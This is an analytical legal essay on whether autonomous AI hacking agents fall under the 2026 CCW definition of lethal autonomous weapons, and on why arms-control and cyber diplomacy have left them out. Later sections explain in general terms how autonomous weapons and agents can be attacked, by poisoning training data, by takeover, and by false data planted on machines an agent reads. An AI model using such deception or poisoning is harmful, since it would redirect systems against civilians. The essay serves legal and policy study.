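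South Korea and others still wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality, and on 31 August in den Bosch they proposed the words "with lethal force". Panama asked what the phrase would mean for a civilian who lost a limb but survived. The next day Belgium warned that it might exclude weapons with no inherent lethal or kinetic capability, and gave "cyber weapons" as an example. The warning makes sense only if Belgium thought the text might cover them without the phrase.

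After hearing objections to the phrase, in den Bosch said he would consider describing the potential effect instead, and the adopted text replaces it with a reference to engagement that results in loss of life. This wording fits cyber operations better, since a power cut can kill people but is not force in the everyday sense. There is no sign that the group had software in mind when it made the change.

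Australia reads subparagraph B as applying only to systems capable of killing, which remain covered when someone uses them in a non-lethal way. The chair's closing explanation, with its emphasis on capability, supports this reading. On this reading, a drone that destroys an unattended transformer is still a LAWS because its warhead could have killed an engineer, but B does not extend the definition to an agent that can only delete photographs. Japan seemed to take a broader view, saying that paragraph 25 as a whole includes weapon systems that do not result in loss of life.

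The bigger difficulty is deciding what an agent is capable of. A drone carries its lethal capability with it, and its makers can test the warhead on a range. An agent's capability depends on the systems it can reach, so the same software may be harmless in a library and deadly in a chemical plant. Most good hacking agents qualify if capability includes everything an agent might do through any machine it might reach, but none do if it means only what the software can do by itself. The definition does not specify how directly a death must follow from the engagement.

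### Scope and later exclusions

The December 2025 draft began with a bracketed phrase limiting the characterisation to the scope of the CCW. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting that September, he described it as a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript. That limit would exclude most known intrusions, regardless of what the software could do, because they took place in peacetime.

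The final negotiations narrowed the rest of the report too. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Earlier versions referred to all international law, but the final one covers only IHL and no longer mentions design and development. This is a substantial loss for software, because a state could develop an agent and use it in peacetime operations for years without the elements applying.

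Subparagraph C of the December draft allows for changes to the characterisation and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". States that want cyber capabilities excluded could therefore ask for this explicitly. The option to exclude systems is mild evidence that a system which meets the description is covered until states exclude it. But the same subparagraph also lets other states propose wording that would include cyber capabilities. Cameroon valued this flexibility because the technology is changing quickly.

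### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Defense Department excludes autonomous cyber capabilities from its policy on autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can select targets and engage them with no more input from its operator. The system does not have to be lethal. But the Directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and neither did the original 2012 version. The Directive gives no reason for the exclusion. One plausible explanation is that American cyber operations have their own approval procedures.

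The Pentagon's exclusion of cyber capabilities doesn't show that its lawyers thought the definition would otherwise cover them, because the same list excludes unguided munitions, which do not select their own targets. The exclusion does show that American officials have known since 2012 that cyber capabilities can be autonomous and have chosen to handle them separately. It doesn't bind the other parties in Geneva, but the United States would need to agree to any CCW text that took the opposite approach.

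The ICRC's definition is easier for software to meet. As quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, it covers a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and "attack" includes neutralising, damaging or destroying a target. The substation agent neutralises its target, so it can meet this part of the definition without killing anyone. But the agent must also be a weapon system, and the ICRC treats AI in cyber operations as a separate concern from autonomous weapons.

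### Four cases

The table applies paragraph 25 to four uses of software, all of them during an armed conflict.

| Case | Is there a weapon? | Does it select and engage a target? | Could it cause loss of life? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to cut the power to an air base | Yes, if disabling equipment is enough | It selects the substation; governments disagree on whether a power cut is an attack | Indirectly, for example at the clinic | Arguable |
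| Code like Stuxnet | Yes, it breaks machinery | It attacks, but its makers may have determined the target | Unlikely | Probably outside |
| Espionage agent that only copies data | No | No | Not by copying | Outside |
| Agent that wipes hospital records | Yes, if deleting data is damage | Only if data are an object | Indirectly, through wrong or late treatment | Arguable |

Stuxnet did more physical damage than anything else in the table, but it is one of the weaker candidates for a LAWS. Its makers apparently had a single plant in mind, which suggests that people determined the target. The counter-argument is that they gave the worm a technical description, and it would have attacked any other plant that matched. By the chair's test, the machines would then be a category within which the worm found its own targets. The view that people determined the target seems stronger to the extent that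 the makers knew of only one matching plant. Stuxnet's lethality is also in doubt, since it sabotaged centrifuges and is not known to have killed anyone.

The emphasis on capability makes the espionage agent harder to classify than it seems. Suppose the agent could also interfere with a hospital's equipment if its operators asked. Under the logic of subparagraph B, a system capable of killing remains a LAWS when someone uses it for something milder, such as copying files. Spying with it would then be a use of a LAWS. But the United States says that every use of a LAWS is an attack, and nobody thinks copying files is one. The simplest solution is to say that software its users intend only for spying is not a weapon, but that brings back the question of purpose, which the chair had ruled out.

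Whether the hospital agent fits the definition depends largely on whether data legally count as an object, which lawyers and governments dispute. If they do not, deleting the records damages no object and the agent has engaged no target. If they do, the agent must still be capable of causing death, and if a patient died after receiving the wrong drug because the records were gone, the deletion would be only an indirect cause. Falling outside the definition would not make the operation lawful, because IHL requires the parties to a conflict to respect and protect medical services, whatever tool they use.

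### Reading cyber in, or out

The argument for including cyber capabilities rests on four premises and requires all of them. The first is that paragraph 25 describes what a system can do, regardless of the technology. This has good support, since Nigeria and Bulgaria both praised the text as technology-neutral and Japan also spoke of a technology-neutral approach. The second is that software can be a weapon, which the Australian definition allows and narrower ones may not. The third is that disabling a system counts as engaging a target, and the fourth is that a death that follows from the loss of that system counts as a result of the engagement. All four are defensible, but governments have not settled the last two even for cyber operations that humans carry out by hand.

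One argument for excluding cyber capabilities is that a weapon is ordinarily understood as an instrument of violence. Sari writes that an autonomous weapon engages its targets "with kinetic force", which software does not do. However, the passage contrasts weapons with software that only advises commanders, so it was not written to settle the status of cyber operations. Stuxnet also complicates the argument because it physically broke machinery.

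Those who would exclude cyber capabilities can also cite the mandate. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, the GGE's subject was lethal systems, and states have a separate forum for cyber operations. These facts explain well why delegates talked about other things, but they are weaker support for reading the text as excluding cyber capabilities. The mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, and SIPRI notes that some people read that phrase as covering more than weapons that select and engage targets.

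A more persuasive argument against including cyber is that counting every death an agent might cause through somebody else's equipment would make a large share of capable AI agents potential lethal weapons, including some that companies sell to test their customers' defences. States are unlikely to have agreed to that without discussing it. But this argument only rules out the broadest reading of the definition. A narrower reading would cover an agent that its users intend for disabling or damaging physical systems in war, that picks the target itself, and whose success would foreseeably put lives at risk. The substation agent fits that description if its users know about the clinic.

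The adopted opening sentence neither rules out the narrower reading nor obliges a state to accept it. A government that deploys such an agent can cite the American exclusion, the disagreement over what counts as an attack, or the word "lethal" in the group's name. To prevent these arguments, the parties would have to expressly include cyber capabilities in the text, and any one of them could refuse.

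## How AI-enabled cyber operations were left out of both sets of talks

The weapons talks in Geneva and the cyber talks in New York have both produced agreed texts since AI agents became able to hack, but delegates at both have rarely discussed agents that pick their own targets inside a network.

| Years | Weapons talks in Geneva | Cyber talks, mainly in New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2012 | None | Russia puts information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. Expert groups start in 2004, and the second agrees on a report in 2010. |
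| 2013–2015 | CCW parties agree to hold informal meetings, which take place yearly from 2014. | Experts agree that international law applies to cyberspace (2013) and propose eleven voluntary norms (2015). |
| 2016–2017 | The parties create the GGE on LAWS, which first meets in 2017. | The fifth expert group ends without agreement. |
| 2018–2021 | The GGE agrees on eleven guiding principles. | The United States and Russia sponsor rival forums, and both forums agree on reports in 2021. |
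| 2022–2025 | Work on the rolling text starts in 2024. | A second Open-ended Working Group finishes in July 2025. |
| 2026 | The GGE adopts its report in September, and the parties give it a new mandate in November. | The Global Mechanism starts work. |

### Geneva: from discussion to drafting

In its first year, the GGE on LAWS agreed that the CCW was the right framework for the subject and that IHL applies fully to these weapons. China was uneasy about the reference to IHL, but was told that the CCW deals with armed conflict anyway, so IHL was bound to be relevant.

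The parties first asked the group for something closer to rules in 2023. According to the United Nations' record of the mandate, the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant drafting the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to do this.

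On the group's last day, 4 September 2026, Robert in den Bosch suspended the meeting with work unfinished, proposed to "stop the clock" and called delegates back for 7:30 p.m. Türkiye could not deliver its statement at the adoption, so it spoke beforehand. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the elements created no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The group adopted the report by consensus that day. The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system does not mention AI.

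The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, which CCW parties hold every five years. Delegations praised the chair but disagreed about nearly all the next steps. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Austria complaining that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more deliberation would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and considered it counterproductive to discuss the subject anywhere else.

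The Review Conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so their support was not enough. The 128 parties instead told the GGE to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends. The Swiss hosts called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

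### New York: a longer dispute about the law

The cyber talks are older and for a long time were much more closed. Each of the first five expert groups had between 15 and 25 member states, and UNIDIR noted in 2017 that no observers could attend, not even other governments. Even so, the 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do through networks. The 2015 group listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction as legal principles, but did not use the words "international humanitarian law".

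In 2017 the experts failed to agree, mainly over how international law applies to cyber conflict. The United States then sponsored another expert group, and Russia sponsored an Open-ended Working Group that every UN member could join. In 2020 the two governments disagreed in their comments on a draft of the working group's report. The United States said proposals for a binding instrument were not specific enough and were premature while states had yet to explain how existing law applied. Russia wanted a binding instrument and objected to the "full and automatic" application of IHL in peacetime, saying IHL covers only armed conflict and information technologies did not currently fit the definition of a weapon.

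The 2021 reports reflected this dispute. The smaller expert group mentioned IHL for the first time, noting that it applies only in armed conflict. The Open-ended Working Group left IHL out of its agreed text.

The problem continued in a second Open-ended Working Group, which ran from 2021 to 2025. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* describes IHL as contentious in one of the group's debates, where some delegations were content with existing law and others wanted new binding rules or a treaty specific to cyberspace. Digital Watch also recorded a debate in which some states supported explicit language on IHL and others resisted it. In 2025 the group's chair circulated a first draft of the final report and then a revision, which CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* describes as the basis for the last session in July.

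The group adopted its final report by consensus that month. The report discusses AI briefly and in general terms, as one of several emerging technologies that could create new weaknesses and make malicious activity faster or better targeted. It contains no rule on software that acts without human approval. The group again did not settle its disagreement over IHL. The report's main achievement was the agreement to set up the Global Mechanism.

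The Global Mechanism began work in 2026 and also decides by consensus. It has one thematic group on specific security challenges and another on capacity-building, which means helping states with fewer resources protect their networks. Neither group is dedicated to AI or IHL, though a delegation could raise both in the group on security challenges.

IHL was the easiest thing to agree on in Geneva but among the hardest in New York. When delegations in Geneva cut the references to other international law from the 2026 report, they kept IHL. States discussing AI in New York also asked how much more dangerous the technology might make an attack, rather than, as in Geneva, how many of the decisions in that attack a person must take.

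### The few times the subjects met

UNIDIR reports that when the CCW parties created the GGE in late 2016, they also noted that the "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS" needed further consideration. The phrase most naturally refers to hacking an autonomous weapon, but it could also cover a cyber operation that is itself autonomous.

The chair of the group gave the clearest invitation to discuss cyber operations a year later, in a discussion paper for the 2017 session. It included the questions of whether autonomous systems were best thought of as physical robots or as virtual machines, and whether autonomous machines could be made secure against hacking. UNIDIR took up the first question in its study that year. It advised the parties to consider whether and how autonomous cyber technologies fitted the definition. It also warned that their discussions of human control could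 have legal consequences for cyber operations even if they chose to leave cyber out.

The delegations acted only on the question of hacking. A guiding principle from 2018 asks states that develop autonomous weapons to consider safeguards against hacking and false data. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, conclude that the GGE had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. "Studiously" implies intent, which is hard to infer from silence, and most delegates may not have thought of the subject as theirs.

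The next recorded mention that bears on the text is Belgium's warning about cyber weapons on 1 September 2026. Two days later, fifteen delegations, including Belgium, gave their first reactions to the chair's revised draft. None of them mentioned cyber operations, according to the session transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the chair had asked everybody to leave the definition aside that day.

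The material prepared for delegates also covered only physical weapons. According to UNODA (2026), UNIDIR used the 2026 sessions to present a field manual with realistic scenarios for applying IHL to autonomous weapons. The scenarios covered air, land and sea, but none involved an operation like the one against the substation.

Autonomy came up even less often in the cyber talks. In December 2019 the first Open-ended Working Group held an informal meeting with companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. Liivoja and Väljataga report that, according to the chair's summary, autonomous features could "significantly reduce the predictability" of information technologies and become a source of "anxiety and mistrust". This resembles the concern in Geneva about unpredictable weapons. But states do not negotiate a chair's summary, and given who attended, the point may not have come from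 a government. Liivoja and Väljataga found that it had not changed how states approached the legal questions.

UNIDIR similarly observed that the earlier expert groups had never taken up meaningful human control or the duty to review new weapons. Even specialists outside government tended to pass over autonomy in cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide by independent experts to the law of cyber operations, mentions in its definitions that worms and software agents can operate autonomously, but it does not examine the legal consequences.

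### Different people in different rooms

The best-documented explanation for the gap is that different people attended the two sets of talks. UNIDIR found in 2017 that the talks had virtually no experts or officials in common, and that the diplomats following each usually worked in different sections of their foreign ministries. CCW meetings were open to all parties, and invited specialists and campaigners took part. The campaigners had done much to push autonomous weapons up the agenda, whereas UNIDIR saw no significant engagement by civil society in the security side of the cyber talks. Nobody has shown that this separation caused the gap, but it is reasonable to infer that it did, because a subject that no single office is responsible for is usually discussed only if someone presses for it.

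Some people understood both fields, and UNIDIR had brought a group of them together in November 2015, including specialists in the law of war, robotics and cyber security. The obstacle was getting their expertise into either set of talks.

This explanation works better for the early years than for the later ones. Since 2019 any UN member has been able to take part in the main cyber talks, and any foreign ministry could have passed a question from one of its delegations to the other. Institutional habit may explain part of the delay, but it seems less likely to explain all of it after 2025, by which time a company had publicly described an AI system breaking into organisations with little human help.

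Some of the separation was also deliberate. UNIDIR advised against merging the talks because cyber operations, unlike physical weapons, raise doubts about basic concepts in the UN Charter, such as "territory" and "armed attack". This is a sensible reason to keep two forums, but not a reason for either to ignore autonomous software, and UNIDIR did not conclude that they should.

### The pressure to reach consensus

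The fear of overloading a fragile negotiation is also well documented, at least in general. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that in den Bosch urged delegations early in 2026 not to suggest new ideas. On 31 August he told them that they had the room for only 30 more hours, which left no time for "lengthy and conceptual discussions". According to the transcript of the opening session in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said the mandate required "nothing less, but also nothing more". The effect shows in the case of Armenia, which wanted the report to cover transfers of autonomous military technology, did not find the subject in the revised draft, and asked for it to be considered in future work.

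The Pentagon's 2012 directive had already excluded cyber operations for this reason. People familiar with its drafting told UNIDIR that the decision was pragmatic, because dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy that officials urgently needed for robots. Liivoja and Väljataga give much the same account, citing a book by Paul Scharre, who led the drafting. This suggests that the drafters left cyber operations out to save time, not because they thought autonomous software was a different kind of thing.

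No delegation appears to have said that cyber operations would break the consensus in Geneva, so this explanation for their omission remains an inference. The pressure on the talks in 2026 also cannot explain why the group did not discuss cyber operations in 2018, when it was still listing possible characteristics of autonomous weapons without having to choose among them. The group could have discussed virtual machines then with little risk to consensus.

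### The wording of the mandates

The record gives little support to the simpler explanation that a narrow mandate kept cyber operations out. The phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS neither includes nor excludes software. The parties called for attention to cyber risks in the same decision that gave the GGE this subject, and the chair raised virtual machines in the group's first year, so both evidently thought the mandate allowed the question.

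The cyber mandates are even broader. Since 1998, the General Assembly has addressed developments in information and telecommunications "in the context of international security", and an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks is clearly such a development. The wording of the mandates is documented, but the claim that it kept autonomous cyber operations out of the talks is a weak inference. At most, the word "lethal" and the reference to the purposes of the CCW gave delegates a respectable reason not to begin discussing them.

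### Secrecy and the dispute over a cyber treaty

Secrecy is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Governments seldom admit to particular cyber operations, and as UNIDIR pointed out, an attack that relies on an unknown flaw loses its value once anyone discloses the flaw. A delegate who knows what the national cyber unit can do therefore has good reason not to offer examples. Secrecy about software also mattered in the weapons talks. On 4 September, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, but that concern was about autonomous weapons in general. States can also debate a rule without revealing a flaw, as they have been doing in New York for twenty years.

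The dispute over a binding cyber treaty is thoroughly documented. Its effect on autonomous cyber operations is an inference, but it fits the positions of the two governments that have done most to shape both sets of talks. Russia has argued for binding rules on cyber operations and against new ones on autonomous weapons. It also says that international humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons, but in 2020 it resisted applying that law automatically to information technologies, partly on the grounds that they were not weapons. Treating a hacking agent as a lethal autonomous weapon would force Russia to reconcile those positions.

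The United States was cautious for a different reason. It considered new cyber law premature and favoured voluntary norms for autonomous weapons. If the Geneva talks took up hacking agents, supporters of a cyber treaty would gain a second forum for pursuing the kind of rules that the United States had been resisting in New York.

These incentives explain why neither government would want to start the discussion, but not why Austria, Mexico and other states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons did not raise the subject. Those states may have feared giving their opponents another reason to refuse such rules, but this is a guess. The separation of experts and the pressure for consensus explain more of the omission, because they apply to nearly every delegation.

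### Room under the new mandate

Delegations can raise cyber operations in 2027. Jurist describes the task as elaborating an instrument on LAWS, which again neither mentions software nor excludes it. The GGE had recommended that the parties endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the characterisation itself allows for later changes. Drafting an instrument may also make the question harder to avoid. Governments could accept the September text as a description even if they interpreted it differently, but before accepting a rule they will want to know which of their own systems it covers.

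The consensus rule would make it much harder to agree on including cyber operations, and states that expect the instrument to become binding have an extra reason to keep its scope narrow. The instrument's legal force is still undecided, which could help a little, because governments often accept a broader scope in a text that does not bind them. But the states most likely to want wide coverage are also among those pressing for a binding protocol, and they may not want to make a non-binding outcome more attractive.

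Any party could state for the record in 2027, without anyone else's consent, whether it understands a lethal autonomous weapon system to include software that meets the description. Türkiye did this with its own reading of the September report before the group adopted it. Such a statement would not bind other governments, but those that disagreed would have to answer it or let it stand.

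## Hacking of autonomous weapons as a concern in the talks

The Geneva talks did take up one cyber risk, the hacking of autonomous weapons. In the substation example, the enemy might interfere with the drone on its way to the transformer. The drone would then be the target of a cyber operation, whereas the AI agent that opens the breakers is carrying one out.

### The guiding principle and what became of it

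In 2018 the GGE on LAWS agreed on wording about hacking, which the CCW parties endorsed in 2019 as the sixth of eleven guiding principles. Under this principle, states that develop or acquire new weapons using emerging technologies in the area of LAWS should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Spoofing means feeding a system false data that it accepts as real.

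This commitment is weak because the principles have no legal force and a government can consider a safeguard and then reject it. The wording also covers only the development or acquisition of a weapon, although owners often don't learn of flaws until the weapon is in service. The seventh principle partly fills that gap by calling for risk assessments up to and including deployment, but it does not mention hacking.

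In the following years delegations argued mainly about whether to have new rules at all. Digital Watch lists proposals ranging from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures. The reference to hacking was gone by the time the group had a detailed draft, and the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS contains no cyber-security measure. Its closest provisions deal with weapons that go wrong without outside interference. For example, states should prevent "unintended bias" in data sets, which does not cover bias that an enemy plants deliberately. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention", but this wording does not rule out changes made by an enemy hacker, who is also human.

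The report of September 2026 very probably has no measure on hacking either. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main provisions of the July draft and proposes two more, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to objects that are military by nature. None of these provisions concerns hacking. According to the UN transcript, none of the main changes that in den Bosch listed in his revised draft on 3 September concerned it either. The transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that he did not mention the subject when he summarised the adopted report the following week. Delegates could have added a measure in the last day and a half, but by then several were trying to remove text.

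The guiding principles are still in place. According to the UN transcript, the United Kingdom cited the principle on legal reviews during the final week to support its preferred wording. Any delegation could have cited the principle on hacking in the same way. Seven delegations that spoke in that part of the debate, including Ukraine and the United Kingdom, discussed testing, bias and explainability but did not raise cyber security.

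States did raise some related risks. Armenia's concern about transfers extended to diversion, in which weapons reach someone the supplier never intended. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly expressed a similar concern about proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non‑State actors". That phrase fits theft and smuggling better than hacking, although an armed group that hijacked a drone would in a sense be an unauthorised recipient.

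The reference to hacking may have disappeared because a rule seemed unnecessary, since no government wants the enemy to control its weapons. But an army's interest in securing its weapons differs somewhat from a civilian's. The army may accept some risk of losing a cheap drone to a hacker, while the people living under its flight path would suffer much of the harm if the hacker redirected it.

### How an enemy could compromise a weapon

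Industry experts appeared to agree that no autonomous machine could be made "foolproof against hacking", UNIDIR reported in its 2017 study.

Much of the problem predates autonomy. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the American weapon systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. All weapons of one class may run the same software, so a single flaw can affect them all. UNIDIR also worried about commercial parts, which may contain errors or deliberate back doors. Armies often secure these parts only after buying them. Using different software in each system would limit the damage from any one flaw but would also make the systems harder to test together.

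An enemy can mislead a weapon without breaking into it. UNIDIR gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone has altered it too slightly for a person to notice. A drone looking for transformers could similarly overlook one or mistake a civilian object for one. Protecting the network would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need access to the drone's computer.

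An attacker can compromise an autonomous weapon during its development by corrupting the training data. Image-recognition software learns from examples, so someone who can tamper with the examples can teach it a mistake. The developers may miss the mistake if they test the software on data from the same source.

In a takeover, the intruder gains control of the weapon and gives it orders. UNIDIR imagined a hijacked weapon attacking civilians, critical infrastructure or its own side. After such an incident, the military might have to ground every weapon of that type while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or a cyberattack.

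An intruder might also cause an escalation without controlling either side's weapons. UNIDIR compared this to stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can step in. In a harmless case, two online booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook to over $23 million before anybody noticed. UNIDIR feared that someone could use a cyber operation to deliberately set off a similar reaction between military systems.

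### What autonomy adds

The main new weakness is that nobody may be watching the weapon. An operator watching a drone's video feed might notice it turning towards the wrong building, but if the drone works alone and out of contact, its owner may not know that anything is wrong until after the attack.

UNIDIR pointed out that a weapon deployed for a long period gives an enemy more time to find a flaw, and that its owner may be unable to repair it remotely, recall it or shut it down. Serious flaws can stay hidden for a long time even in software that experts use every day. Heartbleed, one of the best known, existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it.

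Having an operator watch the weapon does not fully solve the problem. UNIDIR cited a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be very good. Operators used to a system making unexpected but good decisions have less reason to suspect a hacker when it does something strange.

However, autonomy removes one weakness of remotely controlled drones, their dependence on a radio link that an enemy can jam. UNIDIR noted that some people consider this an argument for more autonomy. A drone that needs no link keeps working despite jamming and has no link to hijack, but its owner cannot call it back. The December draft calls for states to be able to deactivate these weapons in time, and if they do this by radio, they must also protect the radio channel. The draft's alternative is a weapon that disables itself, which needs no link and limits how long a hijacker can use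 the weapon, provided the hijacker cannot switch the mechanism off.

Since 2017, AI agents have become able to find unknown flaws in hours, which helps weapons' owners as well as attackers. The Pentagon had already hired the team that won DARPA's 2016 hacking contest to look for flaws in military software. Owners have the advantage before deployment, because they have the source code and can fix what they find. That advantage shrinks once a weapon is in the field, particularly if it is out of contact, while attackers' tools continue to improve.

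### Whether states must secure their weapons

No IHL treaty expressly requires states to protect their weapons against hacking. Such a duty would have to follow from more general rules, most plausibly the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The December draft applies this ban to autonomous weapons by prohibiting their use if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A commander can hardly anticipate the effects of launching a drone that the enemy is known to be able to redirect.

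It is hard to decide how much security is enough. The more plausible reading is that states must take reasonable steps against threats they know about. The rule on precautions supports this because it requires only what is feasible. A commander who learned that the enemy could hijack a certain type of drone would then have to fix the flaw or keep the drone away from towns, but would not have broken any rule if there had been no way of knowing. If any exploitable flaw made a weapon unlawful, Gilmore's findings suggest that few modern weapons would be lawful.

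Legal reviews of new weapons are another possible basis. The December draft also calls for a review when a state modifies an autonomous weapon in a way that significantly affects its targeting, and Ukraine defended this provision in September as a safeguard against misuse. But a state cannot review a change that a hacker makes without its knowledge. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also insisted that each state conducts reviews only in line with its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to review weapons.

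Testing might help more. Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of combat. The United Kingdom would have required simulations only when necessary. Ukraine's standard could reasonably include an enemy who tries to deceive the sensors, although its delegate did not mention one. Without such an enemy, a reliability test reveals little about security. A weapon may recognise transformers correctly in 99 cases out of 100, but an attacker will look for the case in which it fails and try to reproduce it.

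Investigators would also need good records to tell a hacked weapon from a faulty one. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be traceable, which the United Kingdom understood as the ability to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic of its decisions. The UK suggested referring only to explainability, which it regarded as closely related, but the difference matters for hacking. An explanation may show that a drone attacked a clinic because it mistook the building for a substation, but investigators need the history of the data to discover that someone had trained the drone to make that mistake.

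The CCW's protocol on landmines, as amended in 1996, offers a model for a firmer rule. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. States accepted this technical requirement because they knew users would lose control of the mines. They could require autonomous weapons to be protected against takeover for the same reason, though it is much easier to test whether a mine has deactivated itself than whether a computer is secure.

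### Protecting weapons and attacking with software

In 2016 the parties noted the risk that autonomous weapons could be hacked, and in 2019 they endorsed a principle about it, so cyber operations are arguably already part of the weapons debate. But the principle covers only the weapon's owner, not the intruder, so it does not settle whether autonomous hacking needs rules. Even if a state fully secured its own drones, the principle would not restrict it from sending an AI agent into a maintenance company's network.

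Concern about hacked weapons can even be an argument for hacking software. UNIDIR expected cyber operations to become an effective countermeasure to autonomous weapons, and feared that each side would keep developing better attacks and better protection. Disabling an armed drone with code is one of the least objectionable cyber operations in a war, because the drone is plainly a military objective and nobody gets hurt if it lands safely. A defender facing hundreds of drones might not have time to approve each intrusion. A broad ban on autonomous cyber capabilities would therefore prohibit some tools that protect people from autonomous weapons, and the states that fear those weapons most might oppose it.

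The work on vulnerabilities does apply to the agent in one respect, because an enemy can deceive it too. The agent chooses its next step from what it reads on other people's machines, and the enemy could leave false information there, much as someone might alter a road sign to fool a car. If the enemy made a hospital's control system look like the substation's, the agent might shut down the hospital's. A rule requiring states to protect their agents against deception would reduce that risk, but it would still let them use the agents against any lawful target, with as little supervision as they liked.

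The two subjects overlap when an agent hijacks a weapon. If an agent takes control of an enemy's armed drone, picks a target and fires, the agent and the drone together could count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if neither did before. The September definition does not require the parts of a system to have the same owner, and the drone supplies the warhead that the agent lacks. If the agent only makes the drone land, it has not used the drone's weapon against a target, and its status is as uncertain as that of the agent at the substation.

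## Which objections to autonomous weapons also apply to cyber operations

Even if the September definition leaves out the agent at the substation, the reasons for restricting the drone may also apply to the agent. Most of those reasons appear in Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which dealt with armed robots. Some of his premises are true of machines in general, while others make sense only if the machine attacks people.

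### Letting a machine decide to kill

Heyns argued that most legal and moral codes assume that humans should make any decision to take a life. In his view, someone in war has to weigh each death beforehand and accept responsibility for it. Machines can do neither because they "lack morality and mortality", so they should never decide whom to kill. Heyns also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that international humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force and that any death without one is arbitrary. If they are right, the objection applies to killing soldiers as well as civilians, and no level of technical competence could justify the weapons.

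The objection that machines lack morality applies to programs as well as robots, but most cyber operations involve no decision to kill. The substation agent picks a circuit breaker, and if a patient at the clinic dies, no human or machine chose that patient. The drone that destroys an unattended transformer doesn't pick a person either. The objection therefore applies to drones and software that target people, but not to those that target things. Campaigners also emphasize this distinction. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to delegates, Bonnie Docherty asked for the prohibitions to cover systems that target people.

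Software can target people too. Suppose an agent finds and stops the pacemakers of enemy officers. The agent selects each victim, so the objection applies in full. If the agent counts as a weapon, the ban the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would probably apply as well. It covers autonomous weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons", and a pacemaker's serial number can represent its wearer. Here the objection goes further than existing law, because an officer on duty is normally a lawful target.

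Suppose a commander tells an agent to force an enemy military hospital to close, and the agent switches off some of the ventilators. IHL forbids this whether a person or an agent chooses the ventilators. Although the agent has selected only equipment, each ventilator keeps one patient alive, so choosing a ventilator amounts to choosing a patient. It would be strange if the morality of the act depended on whether the agent's list contained names or device numbers. If the agent had instead shut down a server without any sign that ventilators depended on it, nobody would have selected the patients, and the objection would be that nobody foresaw the effects.

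Heyns started from the assumption that humans should make any decision to kill people or subject them to "other grave consequences", which could include a long power cut. This assumption covers far more cyber operations than one limited to killing, but it is harder to defend because it would also rule out civilian software that decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage.

Human approval may also achieve less in a cyber operation than on a battlefield. If its purpose is to make someone feel the gravity of killing, that person has to know about the death. Heyns worried that distance makes killing easier, and an officer who opens a circuit breaker from another continent may never learn that the outage killed someone at a clinic.

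### Effects that nobody can foresee

The law requires attackers to judge in advance whom an attack will harm. Heyns pointed out that autonomous systems work in unstructured surroundings and may behave unpredictably, especially in war and when they interact with other autonomous systems. Users who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot make that judgement, so they should not use the weapon.

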